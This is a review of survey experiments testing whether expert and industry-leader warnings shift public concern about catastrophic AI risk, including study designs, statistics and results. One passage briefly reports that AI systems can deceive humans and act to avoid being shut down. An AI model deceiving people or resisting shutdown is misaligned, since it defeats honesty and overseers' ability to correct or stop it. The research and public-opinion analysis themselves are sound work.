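# Expert, scientist and industry-leader cues in experiments on AI risk attitudes

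## What an expert cue is and how experiments test one

Since 2023, prominent AI researchers, company heads and Nobel laureates have publicly warned that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, at worst human extinction. Pollsters and social scientists have tried to find out whether these warnings raise people's concern about AI and whether it matters who gives them. Their main tool is the survey experiment, in which some respondents learn who holds a view, others do not, and the researchers compare the two groups' answers.

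An early example of such wording is a question that YouGov (2023) put to 20,810 American adults on 3 April 2023. It began with the words "More than 1,000 technology leaders recently signed an open letter". YouGov then explained that the signatories wanted a pause of at least six months in developing certain large AI systems because they feared "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked respondents whether they would support a pause.

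The opening words are a source cue, which is information about who holds or states a view, given to respondents as a reason to take it seriously. The technology leaders are the messenger, the person or group to whom the survey attributes the message. This cue is vague, because "technology leaders" might bring to mind university scientists, billionaires or the heads of the companies that build the systems, and a respondent who trusts one of these groups may distrust another. The number of signatures may matter too, since a thousand signatures suggest that the view is common among people who know the subject.

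### Random assignment and the control group

In that first poll 69% supported the pause, but everyone saw the same words, so the poll can't show how many would have supported it without hearing of the letter. Measuring that takes a control group, which researchers assign at random to see no message or a neutral one. Because chance alone decides who sees what, age, politics and prior worry about AI even out across the groups, apart from luck. *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from EGAP, a network of political scientists, explains that any difference in the answers therefore reflects the difference in what people saw, plus random noise.

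In a split-sample poll, the only difference between the groups is the wording of a question. NORC's *An Alternative Approach to Testing Survey Questions* (2024) calls this a split-ballot experiment. One word can change the answers. In Pew Research Center's *'Good jobs' vs. 'jobs'*, 60% of one random group said that plenty of jobs were available in their area, while only 48% of another said so of "good jobs".

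A second YouGov poll, from 7 to 11 April 2023, randomly assigned each of 1,000 US adult citizens one of three wordings. The first was a bare question about a six-month pause, the second was the original wording, with the signatories and their fears, and the third added a reply from critics, who thought that the letter overstated the risks and threatened useful research. Comparing wordings within one survey is much safer than comparing two surveys, because surveys can differ in other ways. Support under the original wording was eight points lower than a week earlier, although the question was the same. The second poll covered a slightly different population, asked other questions first and took place when the letter was no longer fresh news, and any of these differences might account for the drop.

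### Separating the source from the argument

Most warnings contain a reason as well as a name, so a control group is not enough to isolate the effect of the source. Researchers can vary the two separately by writing four versions of a question, with the name only, the reason only, both, or neither.

| | No source | Source |
|---|---|---|
| **No argument** | The bare question: support or oppose a pause? | The question, after a line saying that over 1,000 technology leaders want a pause |
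| **Argument** | The question, after a line saying that AI poses profound risks | The question, after a line saying that over 1,000 technology leaders want a pause because AI poses profound risks |

Comparing across the top row shows the effect of the leaders' backing when respondents hear no reasons. EGAP's guide calls this an endorsement experiment, in which both groups judge the same policy but only one learns who supports it. Comparing across the bottom row shows what the leaders' backing adds to an argument that both groups have read. Comparing down the left column shows the effect of the argument without any authority behind it.

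An experiment that compares the bare question with a combined message, which contains both a source and an argument, cannot separate the effects of the two. YouGov's original wording is a combined message. If support had risen by twenty points under that wording, the cause could have been the thousand signatories, the phrase about profound risks, or both.

Studies with longer texts have the same problem. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four passages: a summary of worries about controlling AI by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher; an older warning about other technologies by Bill Joy; a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner; or, as a baseline, a magazine article on AI that did not discuss extinction. The experts rated nine statements before and after reading. This design can show which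 passage changed their ratings most, but not whether Russell's standing had any effect, because his passage also differs from the others in argument and tone.

To test whether it matters who gives the warning, researchers must also attribute the same words to different people. EGAP describes one such experiment from the 2008 US presidential campaign, in which respondents read about an immigration proposal and the researchers varied only whether Barack Obama or John McCain backed it. If researchers compare two names without including an unattributed version, they can learn which messenger works better, but not whether naming either one helps. For example, a company head might outperform a professor only because the professor put people off.

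Even a clean comparison of names can mislead, for a reason that Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, set out formally. Random assignment makes the groups alike before they read anything. It does not stop a small change in the text from shifting beliefs about things the researchers never meant to touch. Call the text Z (1 with the detail, 0 without it) and a respondent's background beliefs B. The researchers can credit the detail itself only if

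B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0),

that is, only if each respondent would hold the same background beliefs under either version. Their standard example is a fictional country. Respondents who read that it is a democracy also tend to place it somewhere else on the map. In the pause question, someone who learns that technology leaders want a pause may conclude that the industry would obey one, and support it for that reason, without thinking the leaders any wiser about the danger.

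The suggested check is to ask people about these background beliefs directly and see whether the answers differ between groups. In experiments by Dafoe and colleagues, telling people to consider the case in the abstract did not help. Spelling out the background facts did, but only for those facts and others closely tied to them. The side-inferences are part of the effect if the question is what happens when a newspaper names the signatories, but they confound a test of whether people defer to expertise.

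Experiments that use real warnings have a further problem, which EGAP's guide calls pretreatment. If people in the control group have already heard about the warning, they have in effect received the message, and the measured difference between the groups shrinks. YouGov's second poll began only nine days after the letter appeared, so some people who were asked the question with no mention of the signatories presumably already knew about them.

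### How large a difference has to be

Chance produces gaps between groups even when the cue has no effect at all. The standard error of a difference between two percentages gives the usual size of these gaps:

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group that gave the answer in question, as decimals, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the groups. If researchers repeated the survey many times with new samples, the difference between the shares would vary, and the standard error measures how much. By convention, researchers treat a difference as statistically significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because a cue with no effect would produce a gap that large only about one time in twenty.

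With 1,000 people in three equal groups and support near 60%, the standard error of the difference between two groups is 3.8 percentage points, so a difference has to reach about 7.4 points to be statistically significant. That is more than twice YouGov's printed margin of error of 3 points, which applies to a single percentage from the whole sample. The bare question and the original wording differed by four points, which is compatible with anything from a small fall in support to a rise of about eleven points. Lowering the threshold to four points would take roughly 1,150 people per group, because halving the standard error requires four times as many respondents. The formula assumes simple random samples, but YouGov weights an opt-in panel to match the population, and weighting usually makes the true error somewhat larger.

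The full four-version design needs an even larger sample. To test whether a name helps more when an argument comes with it, researchers have to compare the name's effect when the argument is present with its effect when the argument is absent. With 1,000 people in four equal groups, that comparison needs a gap of about 12 points between the two effects. A small study that finds no effect of the source may have had too few people to detect one.

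### Concern, probability and policy support

Studies also differ in what they measure after the cue. Some measure how concerned people are, some measure support for a policy such as a pause, and others measure how likely people think a catastrophe is, in words or as a number. A person's numerical estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster is often called "p(doom)".

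People's concern about a risk can differ from how likely they think it is. In YouGov's second poll, 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race and 44% thought it at least somewhat likely. For an act of God, 42% were concerned and 62% thought it likely, so many people evidently think such an end likely without being worried by it. Policy support can differ from both concern and perceived likelihood. A respondent may back a pause out of deference to the signatories without being afraid, or be quite afraid but doubt that a pause would work.

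A cue can affect only the outcomes measured after it. In the second poll, the questions about concern and likelihood came before the one about the pause, so the randomly assigned wording could affect only support for the pause. In the first poll, everyone read about the letter before answering the question on concern, so there was no comparison group. Neither poll can therefore show whether hearing about the letter made anyone more worried.

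### The warnings themselves

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published "Pause Giant AI Experiments", the letter behind YouGov's question. According to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer AI systems*, the letter asked laboratories on 29 March 2023 to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) led with the two businessmen, but Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who founded Mila, also signed. The Future of Life Institute (2023) acknowledged that not all signatories agreed with it completely, and that someone had maliciously added false names to an early version of the list.

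Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; no leader from Meta had signed. The signatory list in Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* shows how hard it is to separate experts from executives. It lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic under "AI Scientists", but Sam Altman of OpenAI under "Other Notable Figures".

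Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports that Hinton has also warned about job losses, cyberattacks and biological weapons since leaving Google. He co-wrote a paper in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks. The University of Oxford announced the paper in *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), which included a complaint that sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies. Bengio has argued that scientists must learn to design systems that cannot harm people before anyone moves towards superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks.

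He made that argument in support of a statement that the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The signatories include Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures, eight of them from Nobel laureates. A cue that reads "Nobel laureates warn" would be accurate, but the laureates Hardin lists include the physicists Frank Wilczek and John Mather and the economist Daron Acemoğlu, none of whom won the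 prize for work on AI.

The 2026 statements come from a wider range of messengers. In March, labour unions, religious bodies and campaign groups endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which is about keeping humans in charge of AI. In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. The signatories see a real risk that AI capabilities will outrun human understanding and control, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

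Two other statements that month had Nobel laureates as prominent signatories. Sixteen were among the first 200 or so people to sign "We Must Act Now", organised by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Its text (printed in full in Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*) mentions large-scale job displacement and gains in living standards but no catastrophe. On 16 July more than a dozen laureates signed a declaration in Rome on AI and nuclear weapons. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026) reports that they fear the combination is eroding human control over existential decisions.

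On 28 September more than 20 researchers, including Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, published a paper on the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems that automate AI research produce years of progress in months or less. They wrote in a personal capacity (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*) and named human extinction as the extreme outcome of losing control. Olson reports that they also called such an explosion far from certain and listed obstacles such as limited computing power and diminishing returns. A one-line cue based on this paper could include the famous names and the word "extinction" but omit all of these doubts.

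## Credibility: expertise, honesty and self-interest

Geoffrey Hinton's name gives people a reason to worry about AI only if they think he understands the subject and says what he believes. Psychologists call this combination credibility. It consists of expertise, which is how far an audience thinks a source knows the truth, and trustworthiness, which is how far the audience thinks the source will report it honestly. Because both are judgements by the audience, a researcher can be right about AI and sincere, yet have no credibility with people who have never heard of her or who assume she is after funding.

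Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) made a similar idea measurable by defining expertise as the correlation people perceive between a source's reports and what later checks show to be true. They defined bias as whatever people think pushes the reports above or below the truth on average. Someone who always rates risks ten points too high is biased but perfectly informative, because a listener who knows the habit can subtract ten. No such correction is possible when a source's reports are unrelated to the truth. A person who suspects AI researchers of exaggerating therefore still has reason to listen to them, as long as they sound more alarmed when the danger is greater.

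### Oppenheimer and *Pravda*

Hovland and Weiss's founding experiment on credibility, *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), gave students in a Yale history course a booklet of four articles on current controversies. Each article had two versions, which drew opposite conclusions from much the same facts. Either version could end with the name of a source that most students trusted or one that most distrusted. For instance, an article on whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine named the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its source in some booklets and *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, in others.

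The students did not know the purpose of the exercise. Five days before the reading, they had filled in what looked like a general opinion survey, which mixed the four questions and a list of sources to rate with other items. They gave their opinions again right after reading and once more four weeks later. Sixty-one students came to all three sessions. In half of their 244 readings, the text was attributed to a trusted source.

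In the table, the figure after each source is the share of students who rated it trustworthy beforehand. Net change is the share who moved towards the article's conclusion minus the share who moved away from it.

| Topic | Trusted source | Net change | Distrusted source | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic submarines | Oppenheimer (94%) | 36.0% | *Pravda* (1%) | 0.0% |
| Steel shortage | A planning board's bulletin (81%) | 22.9% | An anti-labour columnist (17%) | −3.8% |
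| Antihistamines | A medical journal (95%) | 22.6% | A mass-circulation magazine (6%) | 13.3% |
| Future of movie theatres | *Fortune* (89%) | 12.9% | A film-gossip columnist (21%) | 16.7% |
| All four | | 23.0% | | 6.6% |

The overall gap of 16.4 points is statistically significant. Students answered 84% of factual questions correctly after reading a trusted source and 81.5% after a distrusted one, so skimming does not explain the gap. They learned the content equally well but were less willing to accept it from *Pravda*.

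Hovland and Weiss acknowledged that they had no unsigned version for comparison, but they attributed the gap mainly to students rejecting the distrusted sources. Almost every student trusted Oppenheimer and almost none trusted *Pravda*, a larger difference in trust than between most pairs of messengers on AI.

After four weeks, the gap had disappeared. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by 10.7 points and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4, leaving net changes of about 12% for trusted sources and 14% for distrusted ones. Psychologists call the delayed gain a sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss suggested that students still remembered some of the content but no longer thought of who had written it. They did not expect this when people associate a communicator so closely with his position that thinking of the issue brings him to mind. That may be true of Hinton for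 people who follow AI news. For everyone else, a survey that measures opinion minutes after the cue may overstate the source's lasting influence.

### Not knowing and not saying

People can doubt a source because they think he has a distorted view of the facts or is hiding what he knows. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes a 1978 experiment in which Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken separated these doubts. Participants read about a town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal drastically and risk financial trouble, or slowly and risk ruining the river permanently. A lawyer running for mayor then gave a speech in favour of the environment.

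Some participants learned about the lawyer's past. If he had worked with environmental groups, they expected a knowledge bias, meaning a one-sided view of the facts. When he then took the environmental side, they thought him sincere but found him less persuasive than a lawyer with an industrial background who said the same thing. Other participants learned who was in the audience. A candidate who praised the environment to environmentalists and tourism businessmen seemed to have a reporting bias, meaning that he was telling people what they wanted to hear. Participants found him insincere and unpersuasive. He did better when he spoke to the company's workers, who had reason to dislike the message.

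Listeners consider why a speaker said something. If the speaker's background or audience would explain the statement, listeners have less reason to think the speaker said it because of the facts. The facts become the most likely remaining explanation when both background and audience would have led the speaker to say the opposite.

Listeners could doubt either the judgment or the honesty of a source on AI risk. They may regard someone who has spent ten years at an AI safety charity as honest but unable to see anything except danger. They may assume that a company's employee knows the truth but keeps quiet to protect her job. Hinton's departure from Google removed one obvious reason for him to hold back, but it didn't address doubts about whether anyone can foresee what AI will do. A company head who calls the company's own product dangerous appears to be giving a warning against interest,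 meaning one that harms the person who gives it, though a suspicious listener may think the warning is meant to advertise how powerful the product is.

Wood notes that several experiments did not find that speakers were more persuasive when they took surprising positions. In one, by Koeske and Crano in 1968, a communicator who said what people expected of him lost a little credibility but persuaded them as well as a communicator they knew nothing about. Wood also predicted that listeners may refuse to believe that the facts support a position very far from their own, however surprising it is to hear it from that speaker. A warning of human extinction is very far from the views of people who have never taken the idea seriously.

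### What a warning is worth

Doubts about an expert's knowledge and doubts about their honesty can have the same effect on how much their warning should count. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI system is dangerous, and an 80% chance that an expert would warn about it if it were dangerous. When the expert does warn, how far the listener should change their estimate depends on how likely the expert would be to warn if there were no danger.

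In 1,000 such cases, the danger is real in 100, and the expert warns in 80 of those. A careful expert, who warns with probability 0.2 when there is no danger, also gives 180 false alarms in the other 900 cases. So 80 of 260 warnings are true, and a warning should raise the listener's belief in the danger from 10% to about 31%. An alarmist, who warns with probability 0.7 when there is no danger, gives 630 false alarms. Only 80 of 710 warnings are then true, and belief should rise to about 11%.

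Bayes' rule expresses the same calculation in odds:

odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning | danger) / P(warning | no danger)

The prior odds are 1 to 9. For the careful expert, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the odds rise to 4 to 9. For the alarmist, it is 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, so the odds rise only to about 1.14 to 9.

The alarmist may be an honest person who can't tell dangerous systems from safe ones, or a well-informed person who enjoys the publicity. The arithmetic is the same, because ignorance and dishonesty both bring the two probabilities closer together. When the probabilities are equal, the warning carries no information. Silence can also be informative. If the careful expert says nothing, the listener's belief should fall from 10% to under 3%, but if the alarmist says nothing, it should fall only to about 7%.

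A warning's effect in percentage points also depends on the listener's initial estimate. The careful expert should move someone from 1% to about 4%, or from 50% to 80%. Two groups could therefore find her equally credible and still shift by very different amounts. Few people think in such probabilities, so the example shows what a consistent listener would do rather than how people reason.

### When the source counts for more than the argument

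Most warnings come with reasons, and a listener can judge those instead of the person giving them. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, describe two routes by which people change their minds. On the central route, people think the arguments through. On the peripheral route, they rely on a simple cue, such as the source's expertise, without examining the arguments closely. How much people think about the arguments, or "elaborate", depends on their motivation and ability, and cues matter more as either falls. Even a highly motivated person may have to rely on the source's credibility if she can't judge the arguments.

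Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested the part about motivation on 145 students at the University of Missouri. They all heard a recording in favour of a compulsory exam for final-year students. The researchers told half of them that the exam might be introduced the following year, when it would affect them, and the other half that it might be introduced in ten years. The recording contained either strong evidence, such as statistics, or weak material, such as personal opinions. The researchers attributed it either to a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor or to a class at a local high school. The table gives average support for the exam on a standardised scale; 18 students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

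| | Expert source | Non-expert source |
|---|---|---|
| Next year, strong arguments | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Next year, weak arguments | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years, strong arguments | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| In ten years, weak arguments | 0.25 | −0.64 |

When the exam was close, the expert label added about 0.1 on average, while strong arguments added about 1.1. When it was ten years off, the label added about 0.7 and strong arguments about 0.3. The difference between the label's two effects only just reached statistical significance. With the exam ten years off, the commission was clearly more persuasive than the high-school class, but no group differed significantly from the students who heard nothing. The commission therefore may not have changed anyone's view.

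The students also judged the source by its arguments. On an 11-point scale, they rated the speaker's qualifications at 6.8 with the expert label and 5.7 without it, but at 7.6 after strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones. If a message about AI combines a scientist's name with a good argument, the argument may lead people to think more highly of the scientist, so asking them afterwards how credible he seemed would not show what his name had contributed.

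AI risk is an unfamiliar and technical subject, so the model predicts that many people will rely on the source. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults, just under half recognised that AI systems can already deceive humans, and fewer still that they can act to avoid being shut down. People who don't know these things will struggle to judge arguments that depend on them, however much they care about the outcome. Those who expect a catastrophe only in the distant future, if ever, have less motivation to try. But anyone can consider whether people could control something much cleverer than themselves without technical knowledge, and those who expect AI to affect them soon have good reason to do so.

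The number of people who share a view can also be a cue. Chaiken (1980) found that uninvolved readers responded more to whether they liked the communicator, while involved readers responded more to whether a message contained six arguments or two. Petty and colleagues objected that readers can notice that a list of arguments is long without thinking about any of them. Readers can likewise notice that a statement has a thousand signatures without considering who signed it.

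If people do rely on the source, the effect may not last. According to Petty and Cacioppo, opinions based mostly on cues fade sooner than opinions based on arguments, are easier to change with counterarguments and predict behaviour less well. A famous name might therefore shift survey answers a lot but have little lasting effect on opinions.

### Whom people say they trust

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) reports how a national panel of US adults rated AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general on 13 qualities. About 1,700 people took part in the latest round in February 2025. The ratings of climate scientists come from November 2023, so part of their lead over AI scientists may reflect the earlier date. The table shows four of the qualities, rated from 1 to 5, where higher is more favourable.

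| | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

AI scientists came last overall. Walter and colleagues attribute this mainly to a belief that AI scientists' work causes unintended consequences, the item on which they scored lowest. But AI scientists trailed scientists in general by slightly more on trustworthiness (0.59 points) than on unintended consequences (0.52), and by only 0.26 on competence. Americans appear to doubt AI scientists' caution and honesty more than their knowledge.

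These doubts are not strongly partisan. In 2025, liberals rated AI scientists 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, compared with a gap of 0.85 for scientists in general. Walter says in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* that AI had not become politicised, "at least not yet". *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that Republicans, Democrats and independents held similar views in October 2025, with 84% to 87% of each group seeing AI as at least somewhat risky for society.

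The label "AI scientist" covers both professors and people who build products at OpenAI or Google. Bryson Gillette's survey, which the Future of Life Institute hosts on its website, distinguished between them. In autumn 2025, respondents most trusted university AI researchers and international bodies for guidance on AI safety. Independent technology journalists and AI researchers at non-profits also ranked high, while one adult in five trusted nobody. When asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, respondents ranked international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations ahead of the technology companies.

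Unlike other respondents, the adults who knew least about what AI can do, about 15% of the sample, trusted company executives and engineers as much as university and non-profit researchers on safety, and most often chose the companies to decide on development. The elaboration likelihood model implies that these people are the most likely to rely on the source, yet they distinguished least between a professor and a company head. The group contains only about 300 people, so the pattern needs confirmation.

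Ratings of government depend heavily on the question. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2025 Ipsos survey in which 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. In a Pew survey the same year, 44% trusted it to regulate AI effectively. Neither question measured whether people would believe an official's warning about AI, and a person might well believe the warning and still expect poor regulation.

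### From trust to persuasion

A trust rating measures what people think of a source in general, which often doesn't match how much a particular message from that source changes their minds. The Yale students trusted *Fortune* far more than the film-gossip columnist, yet the columnist changed slightly more minds about the future of movie theatres. The students may have thought she knew the film business, whatever they thought of her honesty. In *The persuasive effects of source credibility*, Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt (1978) found that a highly credible source could be more persuasive than a less credible one, less persuasive, or no different, and that the listener's initial opinion seemed to matter. Even an admired scientist who predicts a catastrophe can do little to change the opinion of someone who already expects one.

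People can also worry about AI without trusting anyone who talks about it. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 30% of people very concerned about AI's long-term impact trusted nobody for guidance on safety, compared with about 20% of all adults. Perhaps distrust makes people worry, worry makes them distrustful, or both come from a general suspicion of powerful institutions.

People's low opinion of AI scientists' prudence could make the scientists' warnings more or less persuasive. It helps if people think that AI scientists habitually brush risks aside. A listener might suppose that such scientists would warn with probability 0.4 if the danger were real and only 0.05 if it were not. With that likelihood ratio of 8, a warning should raise her belief in the danger from 10% to about 47%, more than the careful expert's warning would. A warning also fits what many people already think. In the survey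 by Eom and colleagues, 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes.

The opinion that scientists are careless with their technology makes their warnings less persuasive if people conclude that they are also careless with their claims, or that they exaggerate the dangers to make the technology sound powerful. The listener then treats them as alarmists, and her belief barely changes. She may also accept the warning but reject their advice, because she doubts that people who failed to foresee the consequences of their own work should design the safeguards.

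## Experiments that combine expert warnings with arguments

Most researchers who have tested warnings of AI catastrophe gave people a whole article, video or talk, in which any authority appeared together with an argument and a tone. None of these studies includes the name-only version of the four-version design, so they can show whether warnings change people's answers but not how much of the change comes from the source. An experiment that varied only Hinton's name could show whether people treat him as a careful expert or an alarmist.

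### Warnings compared with no warning

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 people in total to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real news stories in the style of the *New York Times* so that all the texts would sound alike. The experiments varied the theme but not the speaker, so they can't separate the influence of any expert quoted in a headline from that of the rest of the text.

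In the first experiment, with 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. In the third, with 4,800 Americans that June, the rise was 0.25 points. These rises are about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, only about 3% of the range. That result is no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi adjust for the number of tests. The adjustment matters because they registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of those would pass the usual threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

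For the capability question, participants judged how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm. Someone can think AI capable of a catastrophe without expecting one or worrying about it. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this ambiguity after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact, but their evidence that the headlines changed views of existential risk comes from the capability question.

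The experiments showed no consistent sign that existential headlines distracted readers from immediate harms. In the second experiment, with 3,000 people in Britain and the United States, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after adjustment. In the third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference well within chance.

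A master's student at the University of Oxford varied the tone of the warning instead. A quarter of the 1,200 American participants formed a control group, and the rest each read one of three articles the student had written. Every article explained that AI was advancing fast and could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of human control. One article described only the dangers, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

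The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. On a seven-point scale, 9% of its readers rated the existential risk from AI extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who rated it extremely low was a third of the control group's. The article also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. All three articles increased support for a federal AI regulator. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were not significant.

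The student did not compare messengers, but the result matters for studies that do. If tone alone can change concern this much, a scientist who sounds frightened may worry people more than a calm official does, regardless of what either knows. The study did not fully isolate tone, however, because the hopeful article contained information about solutions that the frightening one lacked. The student also cautioned that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

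### A text made of expert opinion

In *Effective AI Outreach*, Noah Wilson came closer to testing the effect of authority. He randomly assigned 100 Americans to read one of four short texts, each giving a different reason to take catastrophic risk from AI seriously. Twenty were his friends and family, and he recruited the other 80 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

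The first text, as Wilson wrote it, describes who is worried about AI. It begins with "many experts" and reports that the philosopher Toby Ord ranks AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. It then cites the 2023 pause letter, naming Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories, and a survey of 2,700 AI researchers, most of whom put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 5% or more. Besides famous messengers, a consensus cue and a catastrophe probability, the text contains an argument that AI could undermine human institutions gradually, as climate change does its damage.

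Afterwards, Wilson asked people whether the reading had changed their concern about catastrophic risks and their support for federal regulation. He scored "less" as −1, "no change" as 0 and the three degrees of "more" as 1, 2 and 3.

| Text | Average time on the survey | Concern | Support for regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts are worried | 1 min 37 s | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| AI takes its goals literally | 3 min 5 s | 1.24 | 1.60 |
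| An eight-year-old hires adults to run a company | 3 min 11 s | 1.36 | 1.60 |
| Story of a gradual loss of control | 4 min 11 s | 1.88 | 2.04 |

The expert text ranked second for concern and last for regulation, but these rankings mean little because the differences between texts were small. With 25 readers per text, two averages have to differ by about 0.6 points to be statistically significant, and the expert text was never more than half a point from any other. Wilson's own tests also found no significant differences among the four texts. The expert text had about the same effect as the two explanatory texts in roughly half the time, which would be worth testing in a larger experiment.

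The story ranked first on both questions. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes another test of fictional scenarios and likewise suggests that vivid stories are effective, especially when they give the risks a human face. Neither test shows whether attributing a story to a scientist would make it more or less effective.

Wilson emphasises that 79% of his readers reported more concern. That figure is hard to interpret because he had no comparison group that read nothing about AI risk and didn't measure anyone's concern beforehand. Readers had to judge for themselves how much their concern had changed. The survey offered one answer for less concern and three for more, and most readers could probably guess which answer Wilson wanted.

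### News items with famous faces

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to make the public aware of such risks, tested real articles and videos. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes its first study, in which 500 American and Dutch adults each saw one of ten items, with 50 people per item. Some items featured Stephen Hawking or Elon Musk, and one came from the YouTuber PewDiePie. Before and after seeing their item, participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction in the next century. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

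A CNN video with Hawking's name in its title seemed to work especially well. In a comment below Otto's summary, Geoffrey Miller suggested that this might be because Hawking was known as a genius and was less divisive than Musk or PewDiePie. Jakub Kraus disagreed, pointing out that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had no remarkable effect, and that most of the CNN video was an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who spoke very well. The study cannot settle the disagreement because no participant saw Barrat's interview without Hawking's name attached.

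The second study, in April 2023, tested seven items on 350 Americans, again with 50 people per item. The table shows how many participants had some trust in the outlet and how far the average answers moved.

| Item | Trusted the outlet | Estimated chance of extinction | Concern (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist*, on stopping AI going rogue | Over 80% | About +8 points | +1.5 |
| CNN, with Stuart Russell | Over 80% | +9 points | +1.5 |
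| CNBC, with the New York University professor Gary Marcus | Over 80% | +9 points | +1.3 |
| *Time*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 80% | +11 points | +1.3 |
| *Time*, by Barten and Yampolskiy | Over 80% | About +4 points | +1.3 |
| Fox News article on an AI "godfather" | 55% | About +4 points | +0.9 |
| Fox News video on the White House's response | 62% | About +8 points | +0.7 |

The Observatory concluded that warnings from reputable media have more impact. The concern figures fit that conclusion, but the probability estimates fit it less well. The article about the "godfather" has as strong an expert cue as any item on the list, yet it moved the average estimate by only 4 points, compared with 8 for the White House video from the same distrusted outlet. Longer articles also tended to have larger effects, and length, format, speaker and outlet all vary together.

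For its other main measure, the Observatory asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction, and counted a participant as more aware if AI appeared for the first time or moved up the list. About 48% met this standard after the CNN, CNBC and Yudkowsky items, against about 30% for Fox News, but with 50 people per item that gap is just short of statistically significant. The measure also overstates the effect of every item, because it does not subtract people who moved AI down the list, so random changes in answers would push it above zero. And someone who has just read about AI and extinction may list AI only because it is fresh in their memory.

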